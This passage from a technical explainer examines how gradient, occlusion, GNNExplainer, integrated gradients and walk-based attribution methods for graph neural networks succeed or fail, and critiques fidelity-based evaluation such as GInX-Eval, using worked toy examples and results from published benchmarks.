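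|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 14 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| b–c | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The paper also proves that the scores within one layer add up to the logit. In a–b–c, this requires counting each node's own term as a self-edge. In either layer, the self-edges contribute 7 and the other edges 10, for a total of 17. Scores from different layers cannot be added this way, since 8 + 6 gives the gradient of 14 rather than the removal effect of 11.

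These results apply to networks that add up their messages. In a GCN, deleting an edge also changes the node degrees, which scale the messages. Suppose a one-layer GCN without a ReLU runs on the path a–b–c, with W = 1 and a sum readout. The logit is about 2.97. With fixed degrees, the edge gradient of b–c is 0.41, and zeroing the edge's message lowers the logit by exactly that much. Deleting the edge and recalculating the degrees raises the logit to 3, which gives an occlusion score of −0.03. The gradient therefore has the wrong sign for deletion, even though this network is linear in its features. If the edge weight also counts towards the degrees, the gradient is −0.08, which has the right sign but is more than twice the size of the occlusion score.

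### The step to ReLU networks

With ReLUs, layer-by-layer gradients still equal the effect of removing an edge if no ReLU switches on or off as the edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, because the network then behaves linearly along the whole path. In the original three-node example, removing a–b switches off channel 2 at both a and b, so the condition fails.

He and colleagues instead extend their result by assuming that each ReLU is active independently of the others, with the same probability ρ. The expected derivative of a layer is then ρ times its weight matrix. On average, the network behaves like a linear network with the same weights, except that all contributions are scaled by the same power of ρ.

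This is a strong assumption because, in a trained network, the graph determines which ReLUs are active, and removing an edge can change them. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, uses the independence assumption in proofs about training but calls it unrealistic because it makes the activation of a path independent of the input data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, need a similar assumption to show that a GCN spreads the influence of features like a random walk. They report that heat maps from trained GCNs look close to this prediction. That supports the assumption as a rough description of how far influence spreads. It doesn't show that the gradient of a particular edge predicts the effect of removing it from a particular graph, for which the direct comparisons between the two scores are better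 evidence.

### What a soft mask keeps

GNNExplainer searches for edge weights that preserve the prediction, and He and colleagues show how the edges it selects depend on the sign of the edge gradients. With one linear layer, the logit is the sum of one contribution per edge. The model's confidence in its prediction is highest when this sum is largest, so the best subgraph keeps every edge with a positive contribution and drops every edge with a negative one.

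Suppose four neighbours contribute 3, 0.2, 0 and −1 to a node's logit. Edge gradients and occlusion both return these four numbers. An ideal mask with a small size penalty gives the first two edges a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. The mask therefore doesn't distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence, or show that the first edge matters 15 times as much as the second.

The size penalty restores a little sensitivity to how large the gradient is. GNNExplainer keeps an edge only if its gradient, multiplied by one minus the predicted probability, is greater than the penalty α. But α acts as a threshold, so edges well above it still all get weights near 1.

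A second proposition applies to nonlinear networks with any number of layers. If an edge's gradient is positive for every weight from 0 to 1, the logit rises as the weight grows, so the best weight is 1. If the gradient is always negative, the logit falls and the best weight is 0. The condition holds for b–c in the original three-node network, where the gradient is always 1. It fails for a–b, whose gradient drops to 0 once the weight reaches 0.5, which is why the mask could stop there.

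The proposition assumes the other edges stay fixed, while GNNExplainer changes all edges together. Suppose a node's logit is 3 if it receives no messages, 4 if it receives one and 2 if it receives two, and changes linearly between these values. With both edges present, each has a gradient of −2, and removing either one raises the logit by 2. Dropping every edge with a negative gradient would remove both and give a logit of 3, although keeping one gives 4. He et al. acknowledge that considering edges individually may miss such dependencies.

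According to the paper, the entropy penalty has no effect on average at the start, when the weights average 0.5, and afterwards only speeds up their movement towards 0 or 1. This holds only for the average, since a single edge's starting value can still determine where its weight ends up.

### Planted tasks

He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with a rule they call Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of edge scores are proportional.

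Their first test was the negative-evidence task, one of three synthetic benchmarks that Faber and colleagues designed to avoid the problem of networks ignoring the planted motif. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A network with one linear layer predicted whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours and made no errors on the test graph. If a node has more red neighbours, its edges to blue nodes are evidence against the prediction, and its edges to grey nodes are irrelevant.

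GNNExplainer kept the edges that supported the prediction and gave the other two kinds of edges weights near 0. Its mask had a similarity of 0.998 to Positive Gradients. When the researchers reversed the target class, GNNExplainer kept the edges that counted against the original prediction. The first mask minus the second had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients, so a second run can recover negative evidence.

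The close match with the raw gradients is little evidence that the mask captures their size. All edges to red nodes carry the same message through the same weights, so they have equal gradients, as do all edges to blue nodes. A mask that records only signs can therefore match the gradients well here, but it would do worse if edges of the same colour differed in importance. The settings were also chosen to suit the theory, with no entropy penalty, a small size penalty and a learning rate of 0.5 so that the mask would converge.

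In a version with three colours, the similarity to Positive Gradients was again 0.998, but the raw gradients no longer marked the other colours as negative. Each class now had its own logit, and the network could recognise red from red neighbours alone. Blue neighbours then make red less likely only by raising the blue logit. This effect would appear in the gradient of the difference between the two logits, but not in the gradient of the red logit alone.

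The infection task is harder. A four-layer ReLU network has to predict the length of the shortest directed path to a node from any of 50 infected nodes in a random graph of 1,000 nodes. The network also made no errors on the test graph. GNNExplainer's similarity to Positive Gradients fell to 0.847. He and colleagues take this as support for their proposition.

That number is hard to interpret because all the scores are non-negative. If 60% of the relevant edges have positive gradients, a mask that gives every edge the same weight already has a similarity of 0.77 to Positive Gradients. The reported settings, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, probably let weights move only from 0.5 to about 0.57 or 0.43, as do the settings of Ying and colleagues. Weights of 0.57 on the positive edges and 0.43 on the others would give a similarity of 0.85. The result is compatible with a mask whose weights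 have moved in the predicted direction but are still far from 0 and 1.

The same task supports the layer-by-layer result more directly. He and colleagues found that gradients and occlusion were very similar in all four layers, even though the network has ReLUs.

They also searched for the walk with the highest gradient score and recovered 99% of the true infection paths, compared with 91% for an earlier approximate search. They call their search exact, but it keeps only one gradient vector per node. With several channels, a route it discards at one node can be part of the best walk further down, so the claim of exactness seems too strong, even though the search did well here.

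### Sign changes on real data

To test the condition in their second proposition, He and colleagues trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight datasets. Five datasets were for node classification on citation or website networks, and three were for graph classification on molecules, proteins and sentences. They then lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and counted how many edge gradients changed sign.

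In node classification, the gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges, though the share was slightly higher in more nonlinear networks. In graph classification, it changed sign for almost all edges, so the proposition, which requires a constant sign, hardly ever applies there. When an edge's gradient changes sign, the logit rises over part of the weight's range and falls over the rest, and the gradient at weight 1 may not even predict whether removing the edge will raise or lower the logit.

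The kind of task may not be the only cause. He and colleagues describe layer normalisation, which rescales the embeddings, only for their graph classifiers. Rescaling alone can change a gradient's sign. In the one-layer GCN, when the weight of b–c counts towards the degrees, its gradient is 0.08 at weight 0 and −0.08 at weight 1, even without a ReLU. Training graph classifiers with and without normalisation would show how much of the difference it explains. Also, the four- and five-layer GATs on the sentence dataset performed at chance level, and their gradients may not be typical of useful networks.

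GNNExplainer still resembled Positive Gradients on much of the real data. For one document in Cora, explained with a two-layer GCN, the similarity was 0.957. He et al. suggest that the penalties force each weight towards 0 or 1, so the mask may keep edges whose gradient is positive at weight 1 and drop the others, even if the gradient changes sign between 0 and 1. This is plausible, but the weights start near 0.5, where the gradient may already have a different sign than at 1.

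Researchers who try to fool GNNs by adding or deleting edges have met the same difficulty when using gradients to choose the edges. *EvA* (2025) notes that flipping an edge can increase the model's loss when the gradient predicts a decrease, and that two flips together can have the opposite effect from either alone. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) shortlists candidates with the plain gradient, then samples the gradient at several edge weights between 0 and 1. If the other edges stay fixed, averaging the gradient over more and more weights converges to the effect of removing the edge's message, by the same relation that links gradients and occlusion for features. The average accounts for changes in the gradient as the edge's weight varies, but not for interactions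 between edges.

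## Where do gradient-based scores fail?

Sampling the gradient at several points helps when its value at the actual input is unrepresentative. In the three-node network a–b–c, for example, the gradient for a's feature is 0, yet blanking that feature lowers the logit by 2, more than blanking any other feature.

### Saturation

Saturation means the output no longer responds to an input that helped produce it. Here, both sums that contain a's feature exceed the cap of 2. Integrated gradients still ranks a first.

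A ReLU that is inactive at the actual input can hide a feature in the same way. Suppose a network subtracts h = ReLU(1 − x) from the logit, where x is a neighbour's feature. At x = 2, both h and the gradient are 0. But setting x to 0 would raise h to 1 and lower the logit by 1, so the neighbour supports the class by keeping h at 0. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give the neighbour a score of 1.

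Kakkad and colleagues list saturation as a weakness of saliency and guided backpropagation. Whether it affects Grad-CAM depends on where in the network the flat part lies. On a–b–c, Grad-CAM assigns a score of 2 to node a because its backward pass stops at the node embeddings, before reaching the step where the two channels cancel. But if a classifier after the readout capped the total at 4, every gradient would be 0 and the map would be blank, even though removing a's embedding would lower the logit from 4 to 3.

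Integrated gradients doesn't always work this well on trained networks. Simpson and colleagues found a zero-baseline failure on synthetic graphs, where the predicted probability rose by 0.04 to 0.18. The same failure occurred on all three citation networks. The threshold may be part of the problem. Simpson and colleagues rescaled each explanation to run from 0 to 1 and kept the nodes above 0.8. If the lowest score is −5 and the highest is 1, and the rescaling keeps their order, a node with a score of 0 ends up at 0.83 and counts as important.

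Occlusion avoids saturation only if removing one part moves the input out of the flat region. If the cap in a–b–c were 1 instead of 2, the logit would be 3 both before and after blanking a, because b's feature alone brings all three sums to 1. Occlusion would score a at 0, as the gradient does, while integrated gradients would score it at 4/3.

### Redundant evidence

Gradient and occlusion scores can both be 0 when a molecule contains two copies of a toxic group and either copy is enough for the prediction. Let m1 and m2 be 1 if the respective copy is present and 0 otherwise, and let the logit be min(1, m1 + m2). With both copies present, the sum is 2, so both gradients are 0. Removing either copy leaves the logit at 1, so both occlusion scores are 0. Removing both copies lowers the logit to 0.

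Integrated gradients increases the two copies together. Their sum reaches 1 halfway along the path, so the slope for each copy is 1 for half of the path, and each copy receives a score of 0.5. The Shapley value that SubgraphX uses is also 0.5, because a copy adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second.

A score of 0.5 still doesn't reveal that the copies are redundant. Two other logits give the same integrated gradients:

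| Logit | Gradient times input, each copy | Occlusion, each copy | Integrated gradients, each copy | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, m1 + m2): either copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (m1 + m2)/2: the copies add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| m1 · m2: the network needs both copies | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Subtracting the two single occlusion scores from the effect of removing both copies distinguishes the three cases. The difference is 1 for redundant copies, 0 for copies whose effects add up and −1 for copies that the network needs together. This takes one extra forward pass per pair, or 435 passes for all pairs of atoms in a 30-atom molecule. It also misses redundancy among three copies, since removing any two of them changes nothing.

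GNNExplainer has a different problem with redundant copies. If it puts one weight on each copy, the logit stays at 1 as long as the two weights add up to at least 1. The size penalty is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, but the entropy penalty is lower for 1 and 0, so the final mask can show one copy and omit the other. Which copy it shows depends on the random starting values. Such a mask is sufficient for the prediction, but a chemist who replaced only the highlighted group would find the prediction unchanged.

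### Scoring walks instead of nodes

A single score per node or edge also can't show that a route through the graph matters as a whole. Schnake and colleagues therefore score walks. A walk lists one node for the input and one for each layer, so it records where information started and which nodes passed it on. They propose computing these scores with either higher-order derivatives or GNN-LRP, which adapts an earlier method called layer-wise relevance propagation.

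Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and divides it backward, one layer at a time, in proportion to what each input contributed. GNN-LRP does the same but keeps a separate account for each walk. With one channel per node, the rule for a GCN is

R(u, v, …) = R(v, …) · g(v,u) · h(u) · w / Σ g(v,u′) · h(u′) · w, where the sum runs over v and its neighbours u′

R(v, …) is the relevance that has reached v along the later part of the walk, g(v,u) is the GCN's scaling factor for the message from u to v, and w is the layer's weight. If there are several channels, the rule also sums over them. As *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* explains, users can replace w with w + γ · max(0, w). A larger γ gives positive weights more influence over how the relevance is divided.

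On the graph a–b–c, with two linear layers in which each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, the logit is 17. Five walks start at a and score 2 each, and seven start at b and score 1 each. Adding the scores by starting node gives 10 for a, 7 for b and 0 for c. These totals don't show that a's feature also reached the output along the walk a→b→c, which scores 2.

A group of nodes can also be scored by adding up the walks that never leave it, which gives 12 for {a, b}. The remaining 5 of the logit comes from walks that pass through c at some layer. In this linear network, the group score equals the logit that a and b would produce if c were absent.

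You can compute this sum without listing the walks. The final embeddings of a, b and c are 6, 7 and 4, so discarding c's share leaves 13. Dividing the 13 among the nodes of the previous layer gives 1 to c, and discarding that leaves 12. Dividing the 12 among the input features gives nothing to c, so the total stays at 12. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* uses this kind of calculation, which takes one step per layer however many walks there are.

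Finding the individual walks with the highest scores is harder because the number of walks grows exponentially with the network's depth. In a ring of 30 atoms, a three-layer network with self-edges has 30 · 3³ = 810 walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* presents two polynomial-time searches. The first is exact but finds walks through individual neurons (single channels of single nodes). The second finds walks through whole nodes, which users want to see, but only approximately, because each node combines several channels.

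GNN-LRP can also avoid saturation, depending on how its propagation rule treats constants. In the original a–b–c network, channel 2 is ReLU(s − 2). If the rule divides relevance among the messages only, the features of a, b and c score 8/3, 7/3 and 0, as with integrated gradients. If the constant −2 also receives a share, they score 0, 1 and 0, as with gradient times input.

Walk scores don't solve the problem of the two toxic groups. If a node receives a message of 1 from each of two neighbours, it needs both messages to output 1 when it computes ReLU(m1 + m2 − 1), but only one of them when it computes min(1, m1 + m2). If the rule divides relevance only among the messages, both walks score 0.5 in both networks. A walk shows that a signal depended on several edges together, but not how it interacted with signals from elsewhere.

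### Large gradients, small contributions

Because saliency ignores the size of a feature, its scores in a GCN can be independent of what the nodes contain. Suppose a one-layer GCN without a ReLU classifies a document v in a citation network. Its logit is

z(v) = Σ g(v,u) · (w · x(u)), summed over v and its neighbours u

where w now holds one weight per word. The gradient with respect to x(u) is g(v,u) · w. Every neighbour has the same gradient vector apart from the factor g(v,u) = 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), so saliency simply ranks the neighbours by degree, from lowest to highest. The ranking is the same for every class, since another class only replaces w.

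For example, suppose v has d = 3, a neighbour p with d = 2 and a neighbour q with d = 8. Their factors are 0.41 for p and 0.20 for q, so p's saliency is twice q's. If p's words add up to w · x(p) = 0.1 and q's to w · x(q) = 4, their contributions to the logit are 0.04 and 0.82. Saliency ranks the two documents in the wrong order, while gradient times input and occlusion of the features return the exact contributions.

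ReLUs weaken this effect because different channels can be active at different nodes, which gives the nodes different gradient vectors. Experiments would be needed to measure how much they weaken it in a trained two-layer GCN. If the effect remains strong, it could help explain why Llorente and colleagues found almost no difference between four gradient variants. Changing the rule at each ReLU or adding noise would hardly reorder neighbours whose ranking depended mostly on their degrees.

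### More layers

Adding layers can also make the explanations of different nodes more alike. With several linear GCN layers, the factor g(v,u) becomes the total weight of all routes from u to v. On the path a–b–c, with weights that leave the features unchanged, these factors are:

| Layers | Explaining a: factors for a, b, c | Explaining c: factors for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.41, 0 | 0, 0.41, 0.50 |
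| 2 | 0.42, 0.34, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.34, 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.35, 0.30 |

After one layer, the saliency scores for a and c rank different nodes first. After five layers, both rank b first and the factors hardly differ. As the number of layers grows, each factor approaches a value proportional to √d(u), so high-degree nodes rank first whichever node is being explained.

The cause is oversmoothing, the tendency of repeated averaging to make node embeddings increasingly alike. Removal methods can't recover distinctions that the network has lost. In this linear network, a feature's occlusion score is its value multiplied by its gradient, so occlusion scores spread out in the same way, although they still reflect the features' values. Trained weights, ReLUs and skip connections can slow this process, so the table shows a tendency rather than a prediction for any particular network.

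### Does the explanation depend on what the network learned?

If a ranking depends mostly on node degrees, replacing the trained weights with random ones should barely change it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of this kind for image classifiers. The test re-initialises the weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single layer, and compares the new explanation with the original. An explanation that barely changes carries little information about what the network learned. A second test trains a network on shuffled labels and checks whether the explanation still highlights the parts of the image that mattered for the real labels.

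According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad changed a lot in the cumulative version of the test. The outline of a bird stayed visible throughout in the gradient-times-input maps, because multiplying by the pixels puts the image back into the map.

On graphs, the result could be reversed. In the one-layer GCN without a ReLU, replacing w with random weights multiplies every node's saliency by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Gradient times input depends on w · x(u), so its ranking usually does change. The gradient is correct here, since the network does respond twice as strongly to p's features as to q's, but that difference comes from the graph's degrees, which stay the same when the weights are randomised.

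The randomisation test also has weaknesses. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy explanation can do well simply because its noise changes. It also found that randomising the top layers of an image network changes some of its activation statistics only slightly, so a good explanation should keep some resemblance to the original. The second objection probably applies to GNNs too, because their messages still travel along the same edges after randomisation. A fair test on graphs would compare each explainer's scores with a ranking by degree and check whether they move away from it as training proceeds.

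### Neighbours that only relay a message

A neighbour can also affect a prediction even when its features don't. Llorente and colleagues describe this for two-layer networks without self-edges, using a node v with a neighbour u that is connected only to v. In the first layer, v sends its features to u, and in the second layer u sends them back. The features of u reach v in the first layer, but the second layer passes them on to v's neighbours and v doesn't keep them. The gradient of v's logit with respect to u's features is therefore 0, although deleting u would stop v from receiving its own features back from u.

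To measure how much saliency misses, Llorente and colleagues deleted every neighbour with a nonzero score and counted the nodes that kept their predicted class. They compared the result with deleting all neighbours:

| Network without self-edges | Class unchanged after deleting neighbours with nonzero saliency | Class unchanged after deleting all neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 61% | 17% |
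| GCN, CiteSeer | 75% | 20% |
| GCN, PubMed | 76% | 43% |
| GAT, Cora | 22% | 19% |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 31% | 20% |
| GAT, PubMed | 29% | 29% |

In the GCNs, the neighbours that saliency scored as 0 were enough to preserve many predictions. The gap was much smaller in the GATs, probably because u's features enter v's embedding in the first layer and so influence v's attention weights in the second. With self-edges, the two ways of deleting neighbours gave nearly identical results for both architectures.

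GNNExplainer missed the same neighbours. Llorente and colleagues used a version that masks nodes instead of edges, and it scored 61%, 75% and 76% on the GCNs, the same as saliency. Blanking u's features would also give u a score of 0, since those features never reach v. Deleting u would reveal its role, and so would the gradient for the edge between u and v, because v's message travels along that edge to u and back.

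Only PGExplainer gave nonzero scores to all the neighbours that mattered, but this means little because its scores are rarely exactly 0. Its ranking was also poor. If a ranking is useful, more predictions should stay unchanged when the lowest-ranked neighbours are deleted first than when the highest-ranked are. For PGExplainer on Cora's GCN, the share of unchanged predictions, averaged over the course of the deletions, was 0.73 when the lowest-ranked neighbours were deleted first and 0.76 when the highest-ranked were. For saliency, the shares were 0.90 and 0.81.

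Llorente and colleagues advise against using gradient methods on any GNN without self-edges. The evidence supports this advice for GCNs, at least when the scores refer to node features. But the standard GCN has self-edges and GIN adds each node's own vector, so most users won't encounter this failure.

### Salient edges against random edges

In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, a benchmark from May 2026, Guo, Wang and colleagues tested eight graph-learning methods on eight node-classification datasets. For each test node, they took the subgraph within two steps of it and computed a saliency score for each edge by adding the norms of the feature gradients at its two ends. They masked the top 10% of edges and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability, called deletion fidelity. They also measured the drop when they masked the other 90% instead, called sufficiency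 fidelity.

A good explanation has a large first drop and a small second drop. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the first drop and one minus the second, so the score is low if either number is low. Guo and colleagues subtracted the result for random edges and multiplied by 100, so a lift of 0 means saliency did no better than chance. The averages below for GCN, BGRL, GraphMAE and GAT are calculated from the paper's figures for each dataset.

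| Method | Training | Average lift | Lowest and highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFT | Pretrained foundation model | 31.3 | 17.3–63.7 |
| GraphSAGE | Supervised | 27.2 | 12.0–51.8 |
| GIT | Pretrained foundation model | 24.3 | 9.9–53.5 |
| GCN | Supervised | 14.0 | 3.5–23.7 |
| BGRL | Self-supervised | 12.9 | 5.9–20.1 |
| GraphMAE | Self-supervised | 11.2 | 1.2–25.4 |
| GAT | Supervised | 9.9 | 0.2–25.8 |
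| UniGraph2 | Pretrained foundation model | 9.5 | 2.7–24.6 |

Saliency beat random edges for every method, but only GFT, GraphSAGE and GIT had an average lift above 14. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model's saliency scores don't necessarily identify predictive edges. Lift also varied by dataset, and all eight methods had their highest lift on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science.

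A low lift may mean that the model hardly uses its edges, rather than that the gradient picked the wrong ones. On Tolokers, a network of crowdsourcing workers, masking the top 10% of edges lowered the GAT's confidence by 0.1 percentage points, and masking the other 90% didn't lower it measurably, so no ranking of edges could have scored high on that model. If masking edges can lower a model's confidence by at most 10 points, its combined score can't exceed about 18, but if the drop can reach 60 points, the score can reach 75. Dividing each result by the best score any ranking could get on the same model would make the methods easier to compare.

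Scoring an edge by the gradients at its two ends can also miss edges that an edge gradient would find. But random edges are a weak baseline. In a two-layer network, an edge between two nodes that are both two steps from the target is too far away to deliver a message to the target. A rule that chose edges next to the target would avoid such edges, and might account for part of the lift over random edges.

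The lift for a given architecture also varies between sets of molecules. Guo and colleagues removed the 20% of atoms with the highest saliency and again compared the result with a random choice. On Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, the GCN had the highest lift of all eight methods, 59.9. On ChemHIV, which concerns activity against HIV, the GCN's lift was only 2.6, while BGRL and GraphMAE reached about 34. Saliency therefore needs to be tested on each new set of molecules, even if it has worked for a GCN on another.

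## What does a fidelity test measure, and when does it mislead?

Guo and colleagues ran a fidelity test when they masked salient edges and measured the loss of confidence. Researchers use such tests to judge explainers when nobody knows the right explanation, and they assume that removing important parts should damage the prediction. Pope and colleagues applied the idea to graphs in 2019. They occluded every node with a score above 0.01 and measured the drop in classification accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

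Plain gradients did better than Grad-CAM on all five datasets. Two contain graphs of the objects in photographs. The other three contain molecules, labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier (BBBP), inhibit an enzyme (BACE) or activate the estrogen receptor (TOX21).

| Dataset | Gradient: accuracy lost | Gradient: nodes occluded | Grad-CAM: accuracy lost | Grad-CAM: nodes occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
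| Country or urban | 0.40 | 88% | 0.25 | 49% |
| Indoor or outdoor | 0.40 | 86% | 0.25 | 49% |
| BBBP | 0.19 | over 99% | 0.17 | 47% |
| BACE | 0.38 | over 99% | 0.36 | 45% |
| TOX21 | 0.53 | over 99% | 0.11 | 48% |

The shares of occluded nodes can be calculated from the paper's averages for how many nodes the two classes' maps cover together and how much the maps overlap. On molecules, the gradient maps marked nearly every atom, so the test compared an almost empty molecule with one that had lost about half its atoms. Any ranking that marked every atom, even a random one, would have matched the gradient's result.

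Contrastive excitation backpropagation, tested in the same experiment, passes shares of the class score backward along positive weights. On BBBP, occluding the atoms it highlighted, about 31% of the total, lowered the network's accuracy by 0.18. The drop was only slightly larger for the gradient, even though nearly all the atoms were occluded.

The fixed threshold also makes the fraction of atoms occluded depend on the size of the molecule, because Pope and colleagues rescaled the scores to add up to 1 over all nodes and both classes. A uniform map would give each atom 1/48, or 0.021, in a molecule of 24 atoms, and the test would occlude them all. In a molecule of 60 atoms, it would give each atom 0.008, and the test would occlude none.

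The gradient maps for the two classes were also almost identical, differing on less than 1% of the marked nodes. Each atom has 75 features, and some of their derivatives are likely to be positive for either class, which is enough to give the atom a score in both maps. Pope and colleagues therefore considered gradients unsuitable for class-specific explanations despite their high fidelity, and recommended Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size.

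### Necessity, sufficiency and size

Later work uses deletion fidelity (Fid+) and sufficiency fidelity (Fid−), the two scores in Guo and colleagues' benchmark. Let S be the part of the graph G that an explainer scored highest, and let p be the probability the network gives to the class in question. Then

Fid+ = average of p(G) − p(G without S)

Fid− = average of p(G) − p(S alone)

A high Fid+ means that S is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− means that S alone is enough for it. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid− the characterization score.

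Fidelity+ and Fidelity− don't mean the same thing in every paper. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses Fidelity+ for a test that starts with nothing and adds the highest-scoring features, and Fidelity− for one that removes edges in order of importance. A fast drop in the prediction is a good result in that Fidelity− test, whereas under the formulas above a good Fid− is close to 0.

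Neither score adjusts for the size of S. If S is the whole graph, Fid− is 0 and Fid+ compares the prediction with the prediction for an empty graph. A fair comparison therefore holds sparsity (the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out) constant by giving every explainer the same number of nodes or edges. Testing several sizes produces a deletion curve, and the area between the curve and the original output summarises it in one number.

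In the three-node network a–b–c, with the explanation size fixed at one node, occlusion by zeroing features ranks a first, and gradient times input ranks b first.

| Test | Logit lost if S = a | Logit lost if S = b | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature of S to 0 | 2 | 1 | Higher |
| Delete S and its edges | 3 | 3 | Higher |
| Set all features outside S to 0 | 1 | 2 | Lower |
| Delete everything outside S | 3 | 4 | Lower |

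Zeroing the chosen feature favours occlusion's choice by 2 to 1, because occlusion picked *a* by zeroing each feature and looking for the largest loss. Deleting the node instead gives a loss of 3 in either case, so the difference disappears.

The result also depends on which output the test measures. Zeroing a lowers the probability by 0.041, and zeroing b lowers it by 0.011. If the test counts only changes of the predicted class, as accuracy-based fidelity does, every entry in the table becomes 0, because the logit never drops below 0.

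Ties can also change a deletion curve. Gradient times input gives 0 to both a and c, so either may follow b in the deletion order. Zeroing b lowers the output by 1. Zeroing a next brings the total drop to 5, while zeroing c next leaves it at 1.

Papers also differ on which class p refers to. If p refers to the true class and the network has misclassified a graph, removing the part that caused the error raises p. Fid+ is then negative even though the explainer correctly identified that part. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing only correctly classified graphs.

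Feng and colleagues also avoid blanking the removed nodes. When they tested their polynomial network, they kept the edges, replaced the removed nodes' features with features shuffled within the same graph, and averaged the probabilities over ten shuffles. This keeps the feature values realistic but can understate importance. In a molecule made mostly of carbon, a removed carbon atom will often receive another carbon's features, so the prediction may hardly change. For explainers that score edges, they took the endpoints of the highest-scoring edges as the chosen nodes, so the result depends partly on this way of converting edge scores into a choice of nodes.

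### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing part of a graph can produce a graph unlike any the network saw in training. If the prediction then changes, the network may have lost important evidence, or it may behave erratically on unfamiliar graphs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a nitro group, NO₂, which makes molecules in MUTAG mutagenic. As an explanation, the group has only two edges, unlike any molecule in the data.

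In *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023), a trained GIN received only the explanatory subgraphs of toxic molecules. Their embeddings after the readout lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network classified valid toxic fragments as non-toxic. This error worsens the explainer's sufficiency fidelity score.

They also scored three artificial explainers: one that returned the planted or annotated explanation, one that returned its inverse, and one that returned random edges. Their faithfulness score was 1 minus the average absolute change in probability when the network received only the explanation. On every annotated dataset except Benzene, the annotated explanation scored only about 0.5. Random edges scored highest on BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a planted house or a planted ring. The inverse scored highest by a wide margin on graphs of handwritten digits.

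The absolute value may have contributed to these odd results. If an explanation keeps only evidence for the class and raises the class's probability from 0.7 to 0.95, the formula subtracts as much as it would for a fall to 0.45.

Unfamiliar graphs may not always be a problem. Someone who wants to know how the network treats a lone nitro group has no reason to discard its output for that fragment. Zheng and colleagues instead ask how much the rest of each graph adds to what we know about the predicted class, across all the graphs in the data that contain the explanation. A good explanation is a small subgraph for which this quantity, a form of mutual information, is close to 0. Estimating it directly is impractical because there are far too many possible graphs, so they use fidelity as a substitute. The substitute fails when the network's predictions on cut-down graphs differ from its predictions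 on real graphs containing the same part.

### Fine-tuning on the damaged graphs

One remedy is to fine-tune the network on damaged graphs, so that the damaged test graphs resemble its training data. For each explainer, GInX-Eval removes the top-scoring 10% of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the trained network on the new training graphs and measures its accuracy on the new test graphs. It repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. The GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy, so it rises when the removed edges held information that the network can't recover from the rest of the graph.

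A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges came first:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), summed over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

EdgeRank is 0.5 if accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5 when the first 10% of edges are removed, but 0.1 if the same fall happens only as the share of edges removed rises from 80% to 90%.

Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on synthetic graphs containing either a house or a grid. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the edges outside the planted shapes first. With fine-tuning, removing those edges first did not reduce accuracy, while removing the planted edges first caused a sharp drop after 10% of edges were removed. Fine-tuning therefore removed the effect of unfamiliar graphs in this case.

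Random edges carried more information than the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or occlusion, although gradient methods and occlusion had beaten GNNExplainer on ordinary faithfulness. But on every annotated dataset except Benzene, random edges also did about as much damage as the annotated explanation, which is supposed to be the right answer. On those datasets, the test can therefore do little to show that an explainer is good.

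The size of the cut may be part of the reason. The annotated groups cover only 3.9% of the edges in MUTAG, and the smallest cut removes 10%, so even then about 60% of the edges removed for the "true" explanation are arbitrary. The fine-tuned networks were also robust to edge removal. On MUTAG, accuracy was still 85% after Amara and colleagues removed half the edges at random.

More seriously, fine-tuning changes the network under study. Suppose a network learned to recognise toxic molecules by one chemical group, and a second group nearly always occurs with it. If an explainer correctly identifies the first group and the test removes it, the fine-tuned network can switch to the second without losing accuracy. The explainer then gets a low GInX score for a correct explanation. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can delay the drop in accuracy until all of them are removed.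 The score is therefore better evidence of where the information is in the data than of what the original network used.

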